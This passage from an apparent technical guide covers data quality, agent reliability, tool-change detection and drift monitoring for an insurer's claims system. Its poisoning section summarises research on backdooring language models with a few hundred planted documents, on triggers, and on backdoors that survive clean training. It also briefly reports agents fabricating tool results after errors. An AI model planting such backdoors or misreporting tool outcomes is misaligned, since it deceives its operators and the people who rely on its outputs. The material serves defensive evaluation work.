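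Merging datasets can mislead a model even without duplicates. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that many developers had taken all their positive cases from one source and all their negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes patient position as another misleading cue, because the sickest patients usually had their X-rays taken lying down and healthier ones standing up.

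An insurer that trains a fraud classifier on claims from several companies can look for signs that it has learned to recognise the source of a claim instead of fraud. One way is to count the fraudulent and honest claims from each company. If one company supplied all the frauds and wrote its dates differently, the classifier may have learned the date format. A stronger test is to train the classifier without one company's claims and then test it on them, provided they include both fraudulent and honest claims.

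Researchers have been slow to learn these lessons. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* reports similar faults in data for a later outbreak. A 2026 study, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, again combined four public collections from Kaggle. Its authors removed the duplicates they found, but some collections lacked patient identifiers. They acknowledge that undetected duplicates may remain and that they can't guarantee each patient's images stayed on one side of the split.

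### Tampering

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, recommends hashing datasets and signing both the original and every revision. It also recommends keeping a log of changes that nobody can alter without detection. The insurer's one changed file may be a harmless correction, but the seller should be able to say who changed it and why.

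Hashes matter most for datasets that consist of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images. Whoever takes over an address can replace the image after the dataset's makers have checked it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 0.01% of the collection, about 40,000 images, for around $60. A hash recorded when the makers first collected each image would expose the swap.

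### How many planted documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting records in training data to change how a model behaves, for example to create a backdoor. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double this ratio.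 They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the text to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase, and trained each setup with three random seeds. To test this backdoor, they measured how much more random the output became when they added the phrase to a prompt.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but didn't work reliably at any size with 100, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between the two. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

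Souly and colleagues found a similar result for further training, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They planted examples that made an existing model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the gibberish result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, more training on clean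 text slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish could survive further training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. But the behaviour was much weaker in a single run with 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. The number of documents needed probably depends a good deal on what the attacker wants the model to do.

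A few planted examples may be enough to change a model's behaviour when it is trained further on a small dataset. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten planted examples, 1% of the training set, produced the intended behaviour in 39% of targeted cases on average across 12 models. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

Clean data can strengthen the effect of planted data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

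The researchers suggest that the planted lists alone don't show whether the unusual behaviour goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers, and that a model trained only on them tends to link it to the task. The ordinary lists show that it goes with the name. Their experiments used fairly small models, and the clean data had to resemble the planted data closely. But the insurer would create a similar mixture of clean and planted data if it added its own household claims to the bought ones. Training a trial model on the bought dataset alone could therefore make it look safer than it is.

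### Why a random sample misses planted records

A sample of 400 claims works for label errors because such errors are common, but it can miss planted records, just as an ordinary accuracy test can miss a trigger. If ten of the 50,000 claims contain a trigger, the sample has only about an 8% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 13,000 claims, and they would still have to notice something odd about a planted one. If the insurer finds no planted records in its sample of 400, it can rule out only rates above about 0.75%, or about 370 records in its dataset.

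Software can check all 50,000 claims, for example by searching for phrases that always occur with the same label. But if 90% of the claims are labelled "honest", any ten unrelated claims have a 35% chance of all having that label. A phrase planted in ten claims to make frauds look honest would therefore be hidden among thousands of harmless phrases that also occur only in claims labelled "honest".

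The origin records can narrow the search, because an attacker may have access to only one contributor or one batch. The insurer could start by leaving out the 9,000 claims of unknown origin. It should then train on the exact mixture it plans to use and check the finished model for backdoors as well.

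## Measuring systems that call third-party tools

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses which outside tools to call, reads their replies and continues until it produces a final result. In the insurer's original claims system, ordinary code sends each address to the lookup tool. Suppose the insurer lets the language model call the tool instead, so that it can retry with a corrected spelling or ask the customer for a missing postcode. But a bad reply from the tool can then change what the system does next, as well as what it writes on the form.

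The lookup tool can fail the agent in at least five ways:

| Failure | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service is down or too slow | An error message |
| Malformed reply | The reply breaks off halfway | Part of an address record |
| Renamed field | "postcode" becomes "postal_code" | A correct reply with an unfamiliar label, or an error if the tool renamed an input |
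| Altered description | The operator rewrites the text that tells the model what the tool is for | Normal replies, but the model may call the tool at the wrong time or with the wrong input |
| Plausible wrong answer | The tool returns a real address in the wrong street | A reply that looks normal |

A renamed field in a reply often does more harm to ordinary code than to an agent. Code that looks for "postcode" finds nothing, whereas a language model can usually work out what "postal_code" means. (The company hosting the language model can also garble the calls the model makes, but that is a fault of the host and not of the tool.)

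### Twelve measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action |
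| | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives tool failures |
| | Environment | How much survives changes in the format of tools and data |
| | Prompt | How much survives rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
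| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The three robustness measures are ratios, each capped at 1:

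- fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults ÷ ordinary accuracy
- environment robustness = accuracy with reformatted tools and data ÷ ordinary accuracy
- prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ ordinary accuracy

Suppose the insurer's agent fills in 90 of 100 forms correctly in ordinary runs, 81 with injected faults, 88 when the tool's replies have a new layout and 72 when someone rewords the instructions. Dividing each of the last three results by the first gives scores of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.80. A less accurate agent can get higher scores, as it can with the ratio that Corso and colleagues use for shifted data, so the insurer should report the accuracies too.

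Rabanser and colleagues average the consistency, robustness and predictability scores into one overall figure. They leave out safety because an average would hide the rare failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

### Working with repeated runs

If the agent solves a task in four of five runs, p is 0.8 and outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task that the agent fails in all five runs scores 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

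The insurer may also want to know how likely the agent is to succeed three times in a row. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. In general, with c successes in K runs, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is

(ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the K runs)

Cubing the measured rate gives 0.51. This method overestimates on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

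Outcome consistency also has a sampling bias. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest score any task can get is 0.04. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, 20 split three to two (a score of 0.04), 10 split four to one (0.36) and 2 are all the same (1), so the agent's expected score is 0.2. With 20 runs per task it would be 0.05, so comparing agents tested with different numbers of runs is unfair. For five runs, the insurer can remove the bias from the average score with (5 × average score − 1) ÷ 4.

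Consistency can matter even to an insurer that processes each letter only once. For example, two agents might both be right 60% of the time, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of letters, while the other has a 60% chance on every letter. The insurer can find out what the first agent's failures have in common, perhaps handwriting, and send those letters to a person, but it can't do this with the second agent.

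### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and code, and the team used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, wrote five rewordings of each instruction and injected faults into calls with a probability of 0.2. Their conference paper corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's outcome-consistency calculation, so the formula should come from the later version.

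Accuracy rose steadily across two years of models, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was modest even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

Most models scored close to 1 for fault and environment robustness, but their robustness to rewording was uneven. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions were rephrased with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, but on GAIA several models lost a lot. The researchers suggest that misreadings do less damage on τ-bench because it allows only a narrow set of valid actions, while on an open web search a slightly different reading can lead the agent to search for something else.

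The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they look. According to the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects faults also retries a failed call up to three times before returning a result to the agent, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only about 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and an agent that makes ten calls would meet no faults in about four runs out of five. A deployed system may well retry calls in the same way, so the scores could be realistic for some systems. But the insurer can't learn much from them about what the agent does once the retries run out. The seven fault types also don't include a complete reply that contains a wrong value.

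The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They used two benchmarks and only one agent program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Their format changes covered details such as date styles and field names, but not the larger changes that come with a new version of a tool.

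### Errors across several steps

The calculation for ten repeated runs also applies to ten steps of one task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes all ten 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects one. Both assumptions are doubtful, although people often use this calculation to argue that long tasks are hopeless for agents.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 5% of letters are illegible, and the agent fails every step on those and no step on the others. Each step still has a 95% success rate, but 95% of letters get through all ten steps, rather than the roughly 60% expected if errors were independent. The 60% estimate can also be too high. If the insurer measured the 95% on short tasks and the agent gets worse as its conversation grows longer, fewer than 60% of long tasks will succeed. Adding more agents doesn't restore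 independence. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together.

Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps catches and corrects half of its errors, its effective success rate rises to 97.5% per step, and it completes ten steps successfully about 78% of the time. Some errors don't need correcting because they don't affect the result.

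The insurer is better off measuring whole tasks, then testing how far individual errors spread. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests the spread by inserting one wrong but valid input into a tool call and comparing the result with a clean run of the same task. For example, the insurer could change "21 Mill Road" to "12 Mill Road" in the lookup call for 100 letters. If 70 of the finished forms are wrong, compared with 5 in the clean runs, then about 65 in 100 such errors reach the finished form.

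### Errors without an error message

Agents seem to cope much better with failures that produce an error message than with failures that don't. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six language models 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one injected fault per run. Three of the four kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input) produced an error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%.

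The agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value. They also flagged one in 26.8% of runs where the tool worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% was probably luck. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whatever the tool returns, they detected about 44% of the wrong values.

Two obvious remedies didn't help. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, flagged 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than the matching ordinary models. Telling models to check every tool result made no clear difference, although Kraishan tried only one wording on two related models.

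The study also shows why a fault test needs repeated fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, and runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, both within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The comparison covers only the final state of the simulated environment, so it misses errors that leave the environment unchanged, such as an agent reading a wrong value and repeating it to a customer.

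All six models are older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better. Each fault also occurred only once, so a retry could succeed. Still, *AgentCheck* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents, also found that silent data faults were the main weakness across five agent configurations. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes make up a result even after they receive an error message, so error messages aren't a complete safeguard.

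### A fault-injection test for the address lookup

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how the system responds. The insurer can put a small program, called a proxy, between the agent and the lookup tool. The proxy passes on most replies unchanged and replaces the ones under test. *AgentCheck* uses a proxy to hold every tool reply constant except one, which makes it easier to trace a difference between two runs to the fault.

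The insurer could run the test on a copy of its system as follows:

1. Choose 200 past letters for which a person has confirmed the correct address, and save the tool's correct reply to each.
2. Run every letter several times without faults, to measure how much the results vary anyway.
3. Run every letter with each of the five faults, first on one call only and then on every call. Retrying helps with a brief outage, but not with an error in the tool's own data. For that reason, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) makes its faulty tools return the same wrong number every time.
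4. Include several kinds of wrong address, such as another town, another street in the same postcode, and two swapped digits in the house number.
5. Sort the results into right address, referral to a person and wrong address.
6. Leave out runs in which the fault never occurred. In Kraishan's study, two of the faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their runs, because the agent didn't always call the affected tool.

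When the insurer compares two versions of the agent, it should give both the same letters and the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly uses a shared set of random seeds to match faults between systems.

These invented results are for faults on every call:

| Condition | Right address | Referred to a person | Wrong address |
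|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 188 | 8 | 4 |
| Outage | 10 | 178 | 12 |
| Malformed reply | 30 | 150 | 20 |
| Renamed field | 180 | 14 | 6 |
| Altered description | 160 | 30 | 10 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 14 | 66 | 120 |

The agent handles outages well, since it refers 89% of the letters to a person when the tool is down. But its fault robustness for outages is 10 ÷ 188 = 0.05, because the formula counts a referral as a failure. The insurer should therefore set its pass mark on the last column, with a separate limit on referrals so that an agent can't pass by referring every letter.

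The worst result is for plausible wrong answers, 60% of which end up on the form (95% confidence interval about 53% to 67%). The test doesn't show how often the tool gives such answers, so it can't be used alone to estimate how many forms will be wrong in service. For that, the insurer also has to check a random sample of the tool's real replies against another source. If 0.5% of replies are wrong, 10,000 claims would include about 50 wrong replies, and about 30 of those would end up on forms.

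The insurer could then add a check in ordinary code that compares the postcode in the tool's reply with the one in the customer's policy, and rerun the same faults. The check should catch an address in another town but will miss swapped digits in a house number, so the insurer needs separate results for each kind of error. Some letters may contain nothing that contradicts the wrong address, in which case any agent would need a second source of addresses to spot the error.

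### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, and the agent connects to it through a program called a client. *DADL* (2026) describes how the client first asks the server for a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and input format, and can then call a tool by name. The protocol covers this exchange, but the content of the tool list, the layout of replies and access control are left to each server.

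The insurer could connect its agent to the lookup tool this way without writing special code. But the language model reads the tool's description in the list, so the tool's operator can change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence in that description.

The quality of public servers varies widely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. Over three months of weekly tests in *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the share of servers hosted online that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Anyone can publish a server, so these figures probably include many hobby projects, and a commercial address service should do better.

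Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official public registry and found signs of a serious security weakness in 11.1%. After adjusting for the scanner's false alarms, he estimates the true figure at roughly 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. A server's popularity was a poor indicator of its safety.

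Even a working server doesn't necessarily improve the agent's answers. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that letting six models automatically use MCP tools reduced their accuracy by 9.5% on average. Those models are more than a year old, so the figure may not hold for current ones. But the insurer can easily test its own agent with and without the lookup tool.

### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues also traced the published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. To measure the effect on agents, they had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers, following the patterns of real updates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed 13.7% and 14.4% worse with the rewritten tools. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing unneeded tools had almost no effect. Real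 updates could have a larger or smaller effect than the simulated ones.

The public registry gives little warning of such changes. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan's census compared versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. In 51.1% of these, the description, software packages or internet address had changed. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, though most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover. The registry also doesn't record the definitions of individual tools.

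Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change, with 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions changing over 30 days. The other study's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. As a share of the whole registry it is 21%, which is close to the roughly 19% of records that changed over 89 days in Bharti's data. Bharti's descriptions are registry entries of up to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that the language model reads.

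The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. But Bharti found that rechecking this top 5% would catch only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those servers had no history of description changes.

### Detecting a changed tool

No single check covers all five failures, so the insurer needs several:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
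|---|---|---|
| Compare a hash of the full tool list at each connection | Altered descriptions and renamed inputs | New behaviour behind the same description |
| Pin the server's version and host | New releases and moves to another host | Changes the operator makes under the same version |
| Check the format of every reply | Malformed replies and renamed fields | Plausible wrong answers |
| Send test addresses with known answers | Changed behaviour | Errors that affect only other addresses |
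| Check a random sample of real replies by hand | Wrong answers of any kind | Rare errors |

The hash has to cover the list that the server sends to the agent, because the registry doesn't contain that list. The insurer also has to prepare the text the same way each time. Bharti once hashed descriptions without removing stray spaces, although the original program had removed them, and got 34 false reports of a change among 781 records.

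When the hash changes, someone should read the new list, even if all the old calls still work. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 228 pairs of successive releases and found 20 in which the update kept old calls valid but gave a tool more power, for example by letting it accept the location of a file on the user's computer. All 20 came from six servers. The insurer would want to know if an update let its address tool read files.

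An unchanged hash doesn't prove that the tool behaves as before. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a database server that changed data even in read-only mode, while a later version refused the same call. The tool's description doesn't reveal that change. In another example, a request to create a code repository gives only a name. An older version of GitHub's server makes the repository public, and a newer version makes it private. The insurer can avoid this second problem by having its agent specify every setting.

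Test calls can reveal changes in behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same calls to 16 servers over 77 days and found seven tools whose replies had changed, although no server's reported version changed. The final raw count was ten, but the researchers' own equipment caused three of the changes. Some replies should change, for example when a town gets a new street. The insurer should therefore test with long-established addresses and have someone examine each difference before attributing it to the tool.

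The test addresses should also rotate. Suppose an update makes the tool wrong for 2% of addresses. A fixed set of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case repeating the test every day would not reveal the fault. If the insurer keeps 500 addresses with known answers and tests a different 50 each day, it will test them all in ten days and almost certainly find the fault by then.

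## Watching for drift when correct answers arrive late or never

The insurer can't calculate the system's accuracy on most claims while the system is in use, because real claims arrive without the right answers. It can test its lookup tool with addresses it already knows, but an investigator may need months to confirm a fraud, and some frauds are never discovered. The language model's entries are easier to check, but normally nobody rereads a letter once the form is complete.

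A bank that predicts which customers will default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out whether it was right (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). In the meantime, banks check whether their current customers still resemble those whose data they used to build the model.

The first answers to arrive can also give a misleading result. Suppose investigators have confirmed 40 frauds among June's claims by the end of July, and the classifier had flagged 38 of them (95%). By the following March they have confirmed 100, and the classifier had flagged 75 of them (75%). The early figure was too high because investigators started with the flagged claims. The insurer should therefore group results by the month of the claim and compare only figures taken the same length of time after each month ended.

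Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Without correct answers, the insurer can look for drift by comparing new data with a baseline, or try to estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of cases in each category:

PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (new share − baseline share) × ln(new share ÷ baseline share)

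Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the insurer sorts its claims into three types:

| Type | Baseline | June | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
| Theft | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Weather (storm and flood) | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.14 |

A PSI below 0.10 is usually read as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and above 0.25 as significant change that requires action. June's 0.14 would be moderate. But these cut-offs are only a convention. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use these cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

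Those error rates depend on the number of cases and categories. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out a rule that takes both into account. With n cases in the baseline and m in the new period, (n × m) ÷ (n + m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution if nothing has changed. For three categories and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m):

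| Claims in each period | PSI cut-off for 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate if the cut-off is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | practically zero |

So a PSI of 0.14 could easily arise by chance with 50 claims in each period, but with 1,000 it is overwhelming evidence of a change. More categories also make false alarms more likely. With ten categories and 100 claims in each period, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 more than 80% of the time.

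The rule also has a version for baselines large enough to treat as fixed, and it is easy to use that version by mistake. Ba found that using it on two samples of equal size with five categories raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

With enough data, a statistical test can detect changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test detects the change, but few bankers would care about it. The insurer could therefore raise an alarm only when a change is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. To measure the size, they suggest taking the smaller of the two periods' shares in each category and adding these together. In June this gives an overlap of 35% + 30% + 20% = 85%, which is easier to explain to a claims manager than a PSI of 0.14.

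Rare categories can dominate the PSI, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. A rise in subsidence from 0.5% to 4% of claims adds 0.073 to the PSI, while a fall of the same 3.5 points in water claims, from 50% to 46.5%, adds only 0.0025. The PSI is infinite if a category is empty in one period but not in the other. Ba recommends the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite but is less sensitive to shifts, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*.

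The PSI also usually measures one variable at a time, so it can miss changes in how variables relate. If large claims move from water to weather and small ones move the other way, the share of each type and the spread of amounts can both stay the same. Monitoring only the model's scores doesn't solve this, because two changes in the inputs can cancel out in the average score.

### Comparing whole cases

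Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single variables. For letters, the insurer first uses a model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that letters with similar content get similar lists. It also chooses a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of any two lists. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which in words is:

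MMD² = average similarity of two baseline cases + average similarity of two new cases − 2 × average similarity of a baseline case and a new case

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To find out how often chance produces a value that high, the insurer can shuffle the two sets together, as in the two-sample test described earlier.

MMD's ability to detect drift depends heavily on the kernel's width, which sets how quickly similarity falls as two cases get further apart. A common choice is the median distance between cases. In simulations for *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), MMD always detected a mild change when the width was at least half the median distance, but only 6.5% of the time when it was a quarter of that distance.

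In more realistic tests, MMD has both missed drift and raised apparent false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which each change affected a single variable. MMD with default settings rarely raised a false alarm but detected almost none of the changes, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is simpler and compares one variable at a time, detected up to 90% of them. On data from an online shop, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) found that ordinary MMD raised an alarm at 98.4% of the points where the researchers had added no drift, though some of those alarms may reflect natural changes in the data. A faster approximation of MMD with a tuned threshold cut this to 3.2% but detected only 40.2% of the added drift.

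The insurer should therefore first try MMD on pairs of ordinary past weeks from its own records, to see how often normal variation raises an alarm. Random halves of one week would contain the same storms, so comparing them wouldn't show this.

In the classifier test, the insurer mixes 1,000 baseline claims with 1,000 from June, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two periods apart, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should get about 500 of the 1,000 test claims right. If it gets 540, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about 6 in 1,000. The insurer can then look at which columns the classifier relied on. Sometimes it relies on a trivial difference, such as a claim number that goes up every month, so the insurer has to remove such columns before training.

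*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of the classifier test, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The test can't measure the difference using the cases it trained on, so it suits small datasets badly, and it has low power because it only counts right and wrong guesses. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of detecting shifts and found that an ordinary two-sample test on the output of a pretrained classifier worked best. They found classifiers that tell old data from new more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

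None of these comparisons measures accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on single variables ignore the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of loan data, the PSI for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, but the study cautions that drift alone doesn't show that the model got worse. It is more worrying when the opposite happens and the right answers change while the letters stay the same.

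### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The second family of methods tries to estimate accuracy itself. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs the model's confidence in each answer. The insurer could use it to check the damage type that the language model enters on each form, if the supplier returns token probabilities:

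1. Take 1,000 letters from March that staff have checked. The model got 900 right, so its error rate was 10%.
2. Record the probability the model gave to its chosen answer for each letter.
3. Find the threshold that puts 10% of the letters below it. Here, the 100 least confident answers are those with a probability below 0.62.
4. Count how many of June's unchecked letters reach the threshold. If 810 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

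The method only requires the number of letters below the threshold to match the number the model got wrong, which is 100 here. They don't have to be the same letters. The method also assumes that the same threshold will make the two numbers match in June.

This assumption held up fairly well in the original tests. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. Both figures are for models whose confidence the researchers had first recalibrated on the old data. The two text datasets are closer to the insurer's letters, and the average errors on them were 1.6 points for product reviews and 7.1 points for online comments.

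ATC did much worse when the new pictures showed unfamiliar varieties of familiar things. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 7 to 18 points. It still beat the other methods Garg and colleagues tried, but an estimate that may be 18 points out is of little use. The insurer would have a similar problem if it started to cover houseboats.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The other approach uses several models. Their agreement is the share of cases on which two of them give the same answer, and nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate it. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of image classifiers on old and new data. On many datasets, a plot of the models' new accuracy against their old accuracy formed a straight line, and a plot of new against old agreement formed almost the same line. The second line can therefore stand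 in for the first. In its simpler form, the method works like this:

1. Run several models on labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones.
2. Calculate the agreement of every pair of models on each set.
3. Convert the shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which makes the line straighter.
4. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
5. If the line fits well, put the model's old accuracy into the same formula to estimate its new accuracy.

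Suppose the insurer gets a = 0.9 and b = −0.28. An old accuracy of 90% converts to 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.28 = 0.87. Converting back gives an accuracy of about 81%.

A more elaborate version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three models. The results below are for that version, with errors in percentage points. R² measures how well the agreement line fits, and 1 is a perfect fit.

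| New data | Average error, ATC | Average error, agreement | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet pictures | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| Satellite pictures | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.99 |
| Cancer tissue from other hospitals | 11.9 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

On the eight datasets where the line fitted well, the agreement method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. Its main advantage is probably that users can check the fit without labels and know not to trust the estimate if the fit is poor, whereas ATC has no such check.

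The two lines match only for neural networks. When Baek and colleagues tried older kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes. Saved copies from different stages of one training run worked almost as well as separately trained models, so if the insurer's own fraud classifier is a neural network, the insurer could use the method without training several models. The method is riskier for the letters, because nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on the same data, while hosted language models have different and unknown training data.

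### Later methods and comparisons

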